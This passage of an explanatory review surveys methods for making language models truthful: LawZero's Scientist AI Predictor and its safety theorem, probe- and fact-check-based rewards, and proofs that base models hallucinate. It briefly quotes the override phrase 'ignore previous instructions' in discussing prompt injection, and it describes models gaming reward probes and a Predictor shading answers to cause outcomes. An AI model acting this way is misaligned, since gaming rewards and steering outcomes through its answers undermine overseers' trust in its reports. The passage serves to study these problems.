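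This makes labelling much easier. People who disagree about whether torture is always wrong can still agree that a certain philosopher said it is. The rewriting may also help against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document for an AI system to follow. The system would receive "ignore previous instructions" only as something that somebody wrote.

The boundary between verified facts and communication acts is not always clear. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio classed even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. But the 2026 paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Scientists drew both conclusions from many measurements, so somebody must decide which conclusions are certain enough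 to count as facts. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, the host suggested that a first version could use facts that 99.9% of people would accept, and Bengio agreed with the general plan. Such a rule would let common belief back into the factual data. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the rewriting step but doesn't give a finished algorithm.

### What the Predictor estimates

The central network in Scientist AI, called the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's example, it returns 0.05 for "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". An ordinary generator can also assign a probability to that sentence, but this is the probability that someone would write those words. The Predictor is therefore a truth classifier, and it would be trained as the core of the system instead of being added to a generator.

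Training pushes the Predictor's output Q towards a Bayesian posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement, x is the context, Dₙ is the set of n rewritten records, and P₀ is the prior, which gives probabilities before any data is seen and favours simpler explanations. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it approximates this posterior and doesn't adjust its answers to bring about some effect. Such a Predictor can still be wrong, for example because it has too little data.

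Suppose the probability of the mirror claim starts at 50%, and a website then repeats the claim. If websites would repeat it equally often whether or not it was true, the repetition is not evidence and the probability stays at 50%. Suppose a study then finds no extra misfortune among people who have broken mirrors. If this result is 20 times as likely when the claim is false, the probability falls to 1/21, or about 5%.

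Repetition is harder to handle when it is weak evidence. Suppose a website is 10% more likely to repeat the claim if the claim is true. If the Predictor treated 100 such websites as independent, it would raise the odds in favour of the claim by a factor of almost 14,000. To avoid this error, the Predictor must learn that the websites probably copied one another.

Most records are communication acts, so the Predictor has to learn about the truth of claims indirectly. A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that could help to explain a record, and the Predictor gives each one a probability. If the record is a report R that somebody claimed X, then X itself must be among these statements. With no other explanation, the probability of the report is

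Q(R) = Q(X) · Q(R | X) + Q(not X) · Q(R | not X)

If the Predictor gives X a probability of 0.05, and gives the report a probability of 0.9 if X is true and 0.7 if it is false, then Q(R) is 0.045 + 0.665 = 0.71. Training adjusts all three estimates to explain the reports in the data better, so the Predictor has to give X a probability even though no record in the data verifies X. In practice, the Explainer would also propose other causes of the report, such as a tradition of believing X, and the system would average over several sets of explanations.

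LawZero intends to use the Predictor first as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor could also, in principle, reproduce an ordinary generator's next-token probabilities, because the rewritten data keep all the information in the original text.

### The formal argument

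The paper argues for accuracy and safety separately. For accuracy, it argues that with enough data and computation, the Predictor will rarely give a statement a high probability when the posterior probability is lower. For example, giving a statement more than 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9 would count as a failure. Any such failure involves a gap of more than 0.05, so failures become vanishingly rare if the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask. The proof takes only a few lines because the paper assumes this convergence.

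The safety argument concerns whether training could produce a Predictor that gives misleading answers to bring about some outcome. LawZero illustrates the worry with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then makes the prediction come true by playing badly. To avoid such incentives, developers would train the Predictor on a fixed set of records and never reward it for the effects of its answers. They also couldn't choose between versions by comparing their real-world results. A guardrail would withhold any answer that, by the Predictor's own estimate, would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

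The main theorem then gives an upper limit on the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor, one whose answers would still raise the risk of that harm too much despite the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

The theorem sorts the Predictors that random initialisation could produce into groups with similar loss. R is the highest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any group. The limit is C times R, so if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, it would be one in a million. The proof applies this limit to each group and then averages over the groups. The result is only as strong as the case that C and R are small.

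Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental health chatbot would cause such harm only if it misjudged 100 crucial messages with each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a real network's errors often share a cause. If a single blind spot with a 1% chance produced all 10,000 errors, the chance of the whole pattern would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate could fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss, that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice, and that searching for dangerous Predictors could disprove that R is small but not confirm it.

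The full case depends on several premises, most of which the paper supports only informally.

| Premise | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| Enough data would reveal everything that observations can reveal about how the world works | A requirement |
| Facts about the world, and not only what people say, play a central part in the best explanations of the data | An informal argument about simpler explanations |
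| Factual statements keep their ordinary meaning on new topics | An informal argument about language, which the authors want to test |
| The Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask | An assumption |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss | An argument about coordinated errors, not yet established for any specific harm |
| Training doesn't greatly increase their share | An argument from the absence of any reward for consequences |
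| The posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail | An assumption to check for each use |

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the Predictor.

The safety theorem also doesn't show that the Predictor would be truthful. A Predictor that answered 0.5 to everything would satisfy the paper's definition of indifference to consequences, but its answers wouldn't distinguish true statements from false ones. Truthfulness depends on the accuracy argument, particularly on whether the factual form keeps its meaning where the data contain no verified facts.

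### Would the factual form carry over to unverified claims?

Verified records mostly come from mathematics, computing and measurement, but many questions people care about are about history, psychology or politics. Bengio acknowledged in his talk that the factual form would have little training data. A Predictor could learn that the factual form means "true" in mathematics but "what a well-informed person would say" in history.

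Requiring X among the explanations of a report isn't enough to prevent this. In the example above, the Predictor gave X a probability of 0.05 and gave the report a probability of 0.9 if X was true and 0.7 if it was false. If we reverse the meaning of X, its probability becomes 0.95, and the report has a probability of 0.7 if X is true and 0.9 if it is false. Q(R) is then 0.665 + 0.045 = 0.71, the same as before. The Predictor explains the report equally well with the opposite verdict, so other evidence is needed to determine what X means.

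Bengio and colleagues reply that the rest of the data would supply this evidence. The same words appear in the factual form and inside the report, so the network's simplest solution is to learn one meaning for both. That meaning must also fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and reports by other authors. A Predictor that reversed the mirror claim would also have to reverse many related claims about luck and accidents, some of which would conflict with measurements. They also argue that facts tend to cause beliefs, which cause people to write things. If a chemical is poisonous, that one fact can explain warnings in many countries, whereas a theory based only on what people say would have to explain each warning separately.

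This reply is most convincing for topics with some connection to measurements, and weaker when a belief spreads for reasons unrelated to its truth. For example, a long tradition of believing in unlucky mirrors explains texts about them better than any fact about mirrors does. The Predictor could represent the tradition and the truth of the claim separately, as the design intends, but the texts would then provide little evidence about the truth. Without other evidence, the right answer would be an uncertain one, but a network might give the popular answer instead. Bengio and colleagues say that their premises about the factual form still need to be tested and are not proven consequences of the design.

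Some indirect evidence suggests that models won't favour the truth just because it is simpler. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* reports that models of 3.5 to 86 million parameters showed no preference for the correct solution when the false solutions in its mathematical texts followed a consistent rule. In the largest model, the correct solution's share of the probability was 49.3% when the two solutions were equally long, and 50% would be neutral. Another experiment made the false rule more complicated by increasing the number of constants it needed from 1 to 64. If models favoured simpler explanations, the correct answer's share should have risen, but it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

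These were small models trained only to predict text, with no marks and no Explainer. Their data contained no separate measurements that could show that the rule was false, whereas Scientist AI's data would include at least some. The results are therefore a weak test of the design, but they suggest that a consistent falsehood can persist through training if nothing in the data contradicts it.

Joshi and colleagues' experiment with made-up arithmetic is more encouraging. When other agents were consistently truthful, a new agent's truthfulness carried over to an operator it had never used. The factual form is a bit like a new agent that is always right but never mentions some topics. By this analogy, it could carry over to history if some sources are accurate about both history and things that measurements can check. It would probably fail on topics where no source is reliable.

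When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might be hardest, he named the risk that the unobserved statements drift from their ordinary meaning. He said he had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out, and suggested checking the meanings against those of a normal language model. This would probably catch severe drift. But a normal language model learns by imitating people, so the comparison might not reveal a Predictor that had learned to report what people say.

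Bengio and colleagues propose tests that are better suited to this problem. Researchers would ask about the same claim in both forms, check that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and use the factual form for kinds of statement that appeared mostly as communication acts in training. A strict version would remove every verified record about one field, such as nutrition, from the training text but keep what people say about it. Researchers could then see whether the Predictor's answers in the factual form agreed with the removed records or with popular opinion.

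The proposed fallback is for the Predictor to give an uncertain answer, or none, when the meaning of a statement is poorly supported. Bengio relates this to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it holds rather than what people would say. He doesn't claim to have solved that problem, because some of the Predictor's knowledge might not appear in its answers, but he argues that people could trust its confident answers. This depends on the Predictor having converged to the right target. If it had learned to predict expert opinion instead, it could give confident but wrong answers whenever the experts were wrong.

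The 2026 paper reports no experiments with a trained Predictor. The experimental study among the papers on LawZero's research page is about a different question, whether language models can detect noise added to their own activations. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero plans to build a rough early version, which probably wouldn't have the mathematical guarantees, and to demonstrate the approach with smaller models or by fine-tuning existing ones. Fine-tuning would be quicker, but an existing model has already learned from text that mixes facts and claims, so it would be a poor test of the idea that the two forms stay separate because the network has seen them from the beginning.

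## What happens when a model is rewarded for statements a classifier calls true?

Generators trained to raise a truth score usually make fewer false statements, at least on questions like the ones they trained on. The improvement is much larger if the classifier keeps running after training. In a February 2026 experiment that used rewards from probes, false claims fell by 10% when the trained generator wrote alone and by 58% when probes also checked its text and prompted it to repair mistakes.

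### Letting a model judge its own answers

The easiest truth classifier to obtain is another copy of the generator. In *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*, ryan_greenblatt (2021) proposed asking a model questions, asking a second copy whether the answers were truthful, and training the first copy to give more answers that the second judges truthful. This would need a list of questions but no labelled answers.

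He expected little improvement, because the model might learn only a style of answer that its copy rates as truthful, and any gain in truthfulness might not extend beyond the training questions. He also suggested giving the judge relevant passages from a source such as Wikipedia. The post reports no results, although one commenter had heard of unpublished experiments where something similar helped.

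If the judge shares the generator's misconception, training on the judge's scores strengthens that misconception. Suppose the judge gives "bad luck" a truth score of 0.7 and "broken glass" 0.3, which are also the mirror generator's original probabilities. If these scores are the reward and β = 0.5, the probability of "bad luck" rises from 70% to 84% under the optimal distribution, which is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β).

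### Taking the reward from a probe

A probe might do better than a second copy, because activations can contain information that a model's answers don't reflect. Macijauskas (2023) tried this in a Cambridge master's dissertation, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models*. Two 7-billion-parameter versions of the chat model Vicuna answered yes-or-no questions from QNLI about whether a given sentence answers a given question. The reward came from a logistic probe on the activations of a different model, UnifiedQA-v2, as it processed the question together with Vicuna's answer.

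The probe learned from 10,000 labelled examples and reached an AUROC of 0.94. With this reward, the accuracy of the two generators rose from 58.3% to 81.2% and from 69.0% to 87.0%, after training on at most 8,192 examples. Their TruthfulQA scores also rose, but only by about 1.5 points. Macijauskas had hoped to avoid labels by using a method similar to contrast-consistent search, but that method's AUROC on this task was only 0.54, barely better than guessing.

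During training, Vicuna sometimes wrote something other than "yes" or "no", and the probe gave many of these answers high scores because its own training data contained nothing like them. Reinforcement learning therefore made such answers more common, until Macijauskas gave each of them a reward of −1. Even with this fix, training eventually broke down and the model produced nonsense, so the reported results come from versions saved before that point.

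The gains in accuracy are large, but QNLI tests reading comprehension more than knowledge of the world. The probe was also trained on labels for the same task. Macijauskas compared the generators before and after training, but did not compare them with generators fine-tuned directly on those labels, which might have improved just as much.

### Ranking whole answers by their claims

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues scored paragraphs instead of one-word answers. They had Meta's Llama 1 7B write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and GPT-3.5 split each biography into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951". A small fact-checking model compared every claim with the person's Wikipedia article. Each biography's truth score was the share of its claims that the article supported.

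Ten biographies make 45 pairs, and in each pair Tian and colleagues preferred the one with the higher score. They trained generators on these preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a preferred text w and a rejected text l, the loss is

−log σ(β · log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β · log(π(l)/π₀(l)))

This follows from the earlier result that the reward equals β · log(π*/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. When two texts answer the same prompt, the constant cancels, so the expression in brackets is the difference between their implied rewards. Before training, π equals π₀, so the difference is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β = 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the better biography and halves that of the worse one, the difference becomes 0.5 · log 4, or 0.69. The loss then falls to 0.41.

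A second version of the method replaced Wikipedia with the model's own consistency. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "In what year was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and Llama 1 answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group of matching answers. If Llama gave the correct year, 1955, 16 times, the score would be 0.8. But a claim that Ma was born in 1951 would lead to the same question and get the same score. The score therefore mainly rewards a generator for writing about subjects on which the model answers consistently, and does less to reward the right answer about a given subject. A model that consistently repeats a misconception will also get a high score for it.

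Both versions still reduced errors in biographies written by Llama 2 7B. The baseline below is the same model fine-tuned on biographies without any ranking, and the steering method is Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention.

| Generator | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without ranking | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| Fine-tuned, with activation steering | 18.5 | 5.8 | 76.0% |
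| Ranked by own consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |
| Ranked by Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |

Tian and colleagues highlight a 58% lower error rate than Llama 2's chat version (the match with the 2026 figure is a coincidence). This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the chat version is a general assistant and their model was specialised for biographies. When they applied the Wikipedia ranking to the chat version, its error rate on biographies fell by about a third, from 25.2% to 16.9%. On medical questions it fell only from 36.4% to 31.8%.

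They also paid people to check Llama 1's answers from before and after training against Wikipedia, to see whether the generator had merely learned to get high scores from the fact-checking model.

| Task | Judged by | Share correct before | Share correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 58.2% | 84.6% |
| Biographies | Automatic score | 66.9% | 92.1% |
| Medical questions | People | 66.2% | 83.8% |
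| Medical questions | Automatic score | 53.4% | 80.6% |

Human raters found large improvements on both tasks. On medical questions, though, the automatic score rose by 27 points and the human score by only 18, so about a third of the automatically measured gain may not have been real. The trained generators also wrote plainer sentences, and GPT-4 rated the trained Llama 1's answers as less conversational than the baseline's on 31 of 40 questions.

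These generators run without a classifier once training ends, so nothing catches the false claims that remain.

### How *Features as Rewards* works

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) combined probes, long answers and reinforcement learning. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. They generated the answers with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google chat model with 12 billion parameters.

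The researchers started with about 20,000 prompts on subjects such as biography, medicine and law, and had Gemma write four detailed answers to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out every verifiable claim and checked it twice with web search. If the two verdicts differed, the claim counted as "insufficient information". Gemini labelled 65.5% of the almost 5 million claims as supported and 22.9% as unsupported.

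The researchers used these labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations. One locates claims by predicting whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it. The other estimates the probability that a located claim is a hallucination, with an AUROC of 0.94 on claims located by Gemini. Both probes are small networks that combine information from several tokens, which makes them more complicated than the linear probes in earlier sections.

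When a claim's hallucination score reaches 0.7, the system prompts Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it. In one example, Gemma had written that Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times, and it corrected the number to seven. In another, it had named Grace Kelly's mother as Margaret Mae Murray, and it retracted the name without offering a new one. (Her mother was Margaret Majer.)

Two further probes grade these repairs and supply the reward. They also learned from Gemini's labels, and each has an AUROC of 0.88. Retraction is much easier than correction, because the generator only has to say what it is withdrawing. Among the untrained model's repairs of unsupported claims, 69.4% of retractions succeeded, but only 14.7% of corrections fixed the error. A generator rewarded equally for both would probably learn to retract nearly everything, so Prasad and colleagues made retractions worth less:

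- Reward for a correction: p
- Reward for a retraction: 0.65 · (p − λ)

Here p is the relevant probe's probability that the repair succeeded. The program also keeps p, or p − λ for a retraction, between 0.1 and 0.95. The penalty λ starts at 0 and changes after each round:

λ_new = λ + 0.2 · (share of retractions − 0.4)

If 70% of the repairs in a round are retractions, λ rises by 0.06. With λ at 0.2, a retraction that the probe scores at 0.9 earns 0.65 × 0.7, or about 0.46, so a correction with a 50% chance of being right earns more. The original Gemma also checks each repair for readability and specificity. Unreadable repairs get −0.2 and vague ones get 0.

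The adjustment took time to work. Before training, the generator retracted 13% of the false claims that the probes caught and corrected 4%. After 60 training steps, it retracted about half but corrected under 3%. By step 360, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%. The researchers had earlier tried to teach corrections by ordinary fine-tuning on the repair data, which raised the share of corrected claims by only 2 to 4 points.

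The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the generator's text. Training can therefore raise the reward only by changing the text, not by changing how the frozen model processes it, although text can also be misleading. The KL penalty was light (β = 0.02). Because the researchers replaced the reference model with the current generator every 192 steps, the penalty limited how fast the generator changed more than how far it could eventually move from the original.

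This reward applies only to repairs. It does not directly train the generator to write true claims in the first place, so any improvement in its unrepaired answers is a side effect of learning to repair them.

### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested several set-ups on 999 new prompts. The table gives their published figures for the number of false claims per answer in each set-up, averaged over three runs. The counts exclude false claims that the generator later corrected or retracted, but include true claims that it wrongly changed.

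| Set-up | False claims left per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma alone | 17.5 | |
| Original Gemma with probes, repairs inserted in the text | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained Gemma alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained Gemma with probes, repairs recorded separately | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained Gemma with probes, repairs inserted in the text | 7.6 | 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 repairs | 7.4 | 58% |

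The 58% reduction in false claims has three parts. Training alone lowers the count from 17.5 to 15.8 per answer, which accounts for 10 percentage points. Inserting repairs into the text as the generator writes leads it to make fewer false claims later in the answer, which lowers the count to 9.6 and accounts for another 35 points. The remaining 13 points come from the repairs themselves, in which the generator corrects or retracts 3.1 false claims per answer but turns 0.9 true ones false, leaving 7.4.

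So 48 of the 58 percentage points require the probes to run during generation. A developer who trained Gemma this way and then removed the probes would keep only the 10% reduction. With the probes running and repairs inserted, training raises the reduction from 31% to 57%. Choosing the best of 32 repairs adds very little.

The 35 points are surprising because they don't seem to depend much on the quality of the repairs. When the original Gemma inserted its own repairs, only about a fifth of its attempts on false claims succeeded, yet the number of false claims it wrote still fell by 26%. A successful repair can stop later sentences from building on a mistake. Even an unsuccessful one may make the rest of the answer more cautious, because a model is more likely to write carefully after text that casts doubt on an earlier claim.

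Making fewer claims can't explain much of the improvement. The original model made 63.6 claims per answer, and the trained model made 63.4 when it wrote without inserted repairs. Inserting repairs lowered the count by 7%, to about 59, while the number of false claims fell by 39%.

Inserted repairs can also disrupt an answer. Prasad and colleagues give an example in which the trained model was asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case. Partway through its answer, the model retracted a claim by writing that it didn't know of any such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. The researchers found this kind of breakdown in about 3% of answers.

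In the full set-up, the probes flagged only 56% of false claims (recall), and 85% of the claims they flagged were false (precision). Of the 7.4 errors left in an average answer, about 4.2 are false claims that the probes never flagged, 2.3 are flagged claims that the generator failed to repair, and 0.9 are true claims that it changed after a false alarm.

The published reward rules offer nothing for maintaining a claim, so Gemma learned to change whatever the probes flagged. Before training, it maintained about 38% of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, but after training it maintained almost none. A lower threshold would therefore catch more false claims but also spoil more true ones. Rewarding Gemma for defending true claims might fix this, but only if its training included some that the probes had wrongly flagged.

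A retraction also counts as a success in these figures, and retractions made up 1.9 of the 3.1 repairs per answer. Someone who asks for the name of Grace Kelly's mother is better off with a retraction than with a false name, but still doesn't have the answer.

### The same grader before and after

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the claims and repairs used to train the probes, and it also counted the hallucinations in the final test, with the same prompts and tools. A systematic mistake by Gemini can therefore pass through the probes to the generator and be counted as an improvement in the test. For example, if Gemini often rejected true but obscure claims because its searches found nothing, the trained generator would avoid or withdraw such claims, and Gemini would report fewer hallucinations.

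Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, using independent searches, but they report no error rate from these checks. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, the automatic score exaggerated the gain on medical questions by about 10 points, which suggests how far off such a score could be. A similar human check of the final answers would be the most useful addition to the Goodfire result. Bias in the grader seems unlikely to account for the whole 58%, but the true figure may well be lower.

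The generator's general abilities changed little on tests that didn't depend on Gemini's labels. Across ten standard benchmarks, most scores moved by less than a point. The largest change was a fall from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. In a separate comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers over the original's 50.9% of the time. The generator apparently became no worse at writing as its accuracy improved, but it didn't gain general knowledge either.

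The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts and covered biography, medicine, law and citations, all of which were in the training data. Earlier results on probes suggest that performance could fall on unfamiliar topics, but this test didn't include any.

### How much cheaper is a probe?

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every repair, and there were 32,768 repairs in each step. Having Gemini grade all of them would have cost about $344,064 over the first 300 steps:

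32,768 × 300 × $35/1,000 = $344,064

The $35 is the price of 1,000 requests with web search. Running the reward pipeline for the same 300 steps cost about $3,818 (12.43 hours on 128 processors at $2.40 an hour each). This is the basis for the claim that the method is about 90 times cheaper.

That comparison leaves out the cost of labelling data for the probes. Gemini verified nearly 5 million claims twice each, in batches of ten, or about a million requests. It also graded about 660,000 repairs. At $35 per thousand requests, this labelling would have cost roughly $58,000. Including it makes the probe method about six times cheaper, rather than 90 times, over these 300 steps. The advantage would grow with longer training or repeated experiments, because developers pay for the labels only once. The estimate for Gemini is also conservative, since it covers only search fees.

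Tian and colleagues instead scored a fixed set of answers once and trained on the resulting pairs. This avoided most of the work because they didn't need to score new answers as the generator changed. For a narrow task with good reference texts, their method is probably simpler. Probes are more useful when training requires millions of scores or when the developer also wants to check text as the generator writes it.

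### Judge models and reference texts

Gemma could also have graded its own repairs, much as ryan_greenblatt proposed in 2021. Prasad and colleagues tested this without any training. They had the original model write 256 repairs for each false claim the probes detected, then chose among the repairs using either the reward probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. A repair picked at random succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 22% for repairs chosen by Gemma's ratings and 34% for those chosen by the probes.

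In an earlier version of the project, they trained the generator on Gemma's ratings, and it hallucinated more than before. They attribute this to Gemma being poor at telling good repairs from bad ones. The paper gives no numbers for the experiment, and they didn't repeat it with the final method because it was too expensive. It is still the closest published test of the self-judging idea in this report, and it supports the worry about judges that share the generator's mistakes.

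Wang and colleagues had more success asking Claude about its own answers, but they were trying to detect lies. Gemma's hallucinations are mostly honest errors about obscure details, which are probably harder for the model to recognise than lies.

The probes' advantage means that Gemma's activations contain information that its ratings don't express. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* announcement offers some possible reasons. The model may not reliably identify whether a task calls for recalling facts or making things up, as in fiction. Or the parts of the network that check a fact may have little influence on the parts that write the answer. Nobody has tested these explanations for Gemma. Apart from their access to activations, the probes had the advantage of training on hundreds of thousands of graded repairs, while Gemma rated repairs from a prompt alone.

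Checking against reference texts avoids shared mistakes as long as the references are correct. Tian and colleagues used Wikipedia. *SARGO* (2026), which trains models to describe images, uses captions and lists of the objects in each picture. The paper also addresses the difficulty that developers of any practical system want answers to be complete and well written as well as true.

Suppose the reward for a description is the sum of a factuality score and a coverage score. A description with 0.5 for factuality and 0.9 for coverage gets 1.4, while a more accurate one with 0.8 and 0.4 gets 1.2. If these are the only two descriptions in the group, training will reinforce the less accurate one. *SARGO* detects such conflicts by calculating two advantages for each description:

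A = (r − μ)/σ

Here r is the description's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation used to put it on a common scale. The method calculates two advantages, one from the combined reward and one from factuality alone. If both have the same sign, it uses the references to determine which words receive most of the credit or blame. If the signs differ, it spreads the update evenly over the whole description. Whether the description is reinforced still depends on the combined reward, so the method can favour a less accurate description if it covers more.

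Prasad and colleagues instead treat readability and specificity as requirements. A repair that fails them gets a reward of zero or less, even if it is true. Otherwise, the reward is based on the probe's score, so extra polish can't make up for a false correction. This works for short repairs, where "specific enough" is nearly a yes-or-no question. For a long answer, a developer would have to decide how much missing information is acceptable.

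### Learning to classify without a reward

A truth signal may improve a generator even when nothing rewards its output, as a method from July 2026 shows. Sina's *南加州大学新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how University of Southern California researchers trained language models to classify each token of a summary as reliable or not. The training summaries contained deliberate errors, such as a changed date, and every altered word was marked. After training, the researchers removed the classification head but kept the changes to the network's inner layers, and the model then wrote summaries in the usual way.

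In this case the generator apparently did write differently, although the mirror example showed that training a separate truth head doesn't require it to. According to Sina, the method had the highest average factual accuracy on 11 sets of summaries for two of the three models tested, without making the summaries noticeably shorter. Changing the middle layers worked best, while changing only the last few sometimes made the results worse than no training.

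An automatic scorer produced these results by checking whether each summary matched its source document, which is easier than determining whether a claim about the world is true. The Qwen3-8B model also improved somewhat when trained on random labels, so learning which words were wrong can't explain all of its gain. Llama and Gemma got worse with random labels, which is better evidence that the labels matter.

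## What should the model do when no classifier could know?

The methods so far all rely on something that can separate true answers from false ones, such as the generator's activations or a web search, but for some questions nothing can. If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a generator and a truth classifier trained on that text have no basis for favouring any of the 365 possible dates. The best response is "I don't know", but models often guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

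### Generating is at least as hard as classifying

Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks, generating valid statements and classifying statements as valid or as errors. In the classification task, half of the statements come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half come at random from the set of all plausible errors. Any generator can be used as a classifier by accepting a statement if the generator gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and rejecting it otherwise.

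Write err for the share of errors in the generator's output, and err_c for the share of statements that this classifier gets wrong. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. A birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so for birthdays it is 1/364. The term δ is the absolute difference between the total probability the generator gives to the statements the classifier accepts and the total frequency of those statements in the training text. Pre-training keeps δ small, because a generator that gave these statements too much or too little probability overall could lower its loss by rescaling their probabilities.

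The proof has one step for each kind of mistake the classifier can make. Suppose the classifier accepts a share a of the errors. The generator gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes accepted errors with probability at least a. Suppose the classifier also rejects a share b of the valid training text. The generator then puts a total probability of at least b − δ on rejected statements. The valid ones each have a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest is on rejected errors. Accepted and rejected errors together therefore have a probability of at least a + b − |V|/|E| − δ. The classifier is given equal numbers of valid statements and errors, so err_c is (a + b)/2, which gives the inequality.

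For a generator that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates, the bound nearly equals the actual error rate. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and is wrong half the time. With δ at 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, and the generator's actual error rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.7%.

The classifier in this inequality uses only the generator's own probabilities. A probe, or a classifier that can search the web, may use more information. The inequality limits what text prediction achieves alone, not how much such a classifier could improve the generator.

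Some errors also come from a weak model rather than missing information. A better model fixes these, but it can't work out a birthday that nobody wrote down. A model that sees only the previous two words can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "She lost it and was completely out of". On an equal mix of "She" and "He" sentences, it must be wrong at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably.

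### Facts that appear once

Predicting a generator's error rate requires knowing how often it will need a fact that was missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the facts that appear exactly once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these mentions are the only one for that person. If we hide one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that birthday. By the same reasoning, about 20% of new mentions will concern birthdays missing from the training text. A base model that gives dates as often as its training text does will guess in these cases and nearly always be wrong, so its error rate on birthdays should be at least about 20%.

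The number of facts that appear once in the training data serves only to estimate how many are missing from it. The generator may well have memorised the ones that appear once, and most of the predicted errors concern facts that don't appear at all.

The exact result has more correction terms. With s for the share of training examples whose fact appears once and N for the number of examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

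err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For s = 20%, the bound is 18.9% minus δ when N = 1 billion but only 7.7% minus δ when N = 1 million, so it is informative mainly for large collections of facts. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly s, so the bound cannot be raised much for large N. An earlier version of the theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, did not cover questions or the option of declining to answer them.

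The theorem assumes that each fact is random and independent of the others, so nothing else in the text helps to predict it. This is close to true for birthdays, but a name may help to predict a nationality, and a job title a degree. For facts like these, a model can do better than the bound suggests. The theorem also assumes that people ask questions in the same proportions as the training text covers them. Finally, it assumes that the training text has no errors, which probably makes the bound too low for real models, since their training text contains mistakes.

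### Why declining escapes the bound

A model that always declines to answer makes no errors, and the δ term keeps the inequality consistent with this. Suppose the training text answers a birthday question 90% of the time and otherwise says "I don't know". A generator that always declines puts all its probability on a response with a probability of only 10% in the training text, so δ is 0.9. Its classifier accepts "I don't know" and rejects the correct date, which makes err_c 0.45. There are now two valid responses, so the bound is 0.90 − 2/364 − 0.90. This is slightly below zero, so an error rate of zero satisfies it.

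If a generator declines to answer more often than the writers of its training text did, it gets worse at predicting text. δ measures this kind of miscalibration, and a model can have it while still being well calibrated about whether an answer is right. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a database of questions and answers, with a calculator and a rule to decline everything else, would never hallucinate. Their bound applies to base models, and post-training can move a model away from it.

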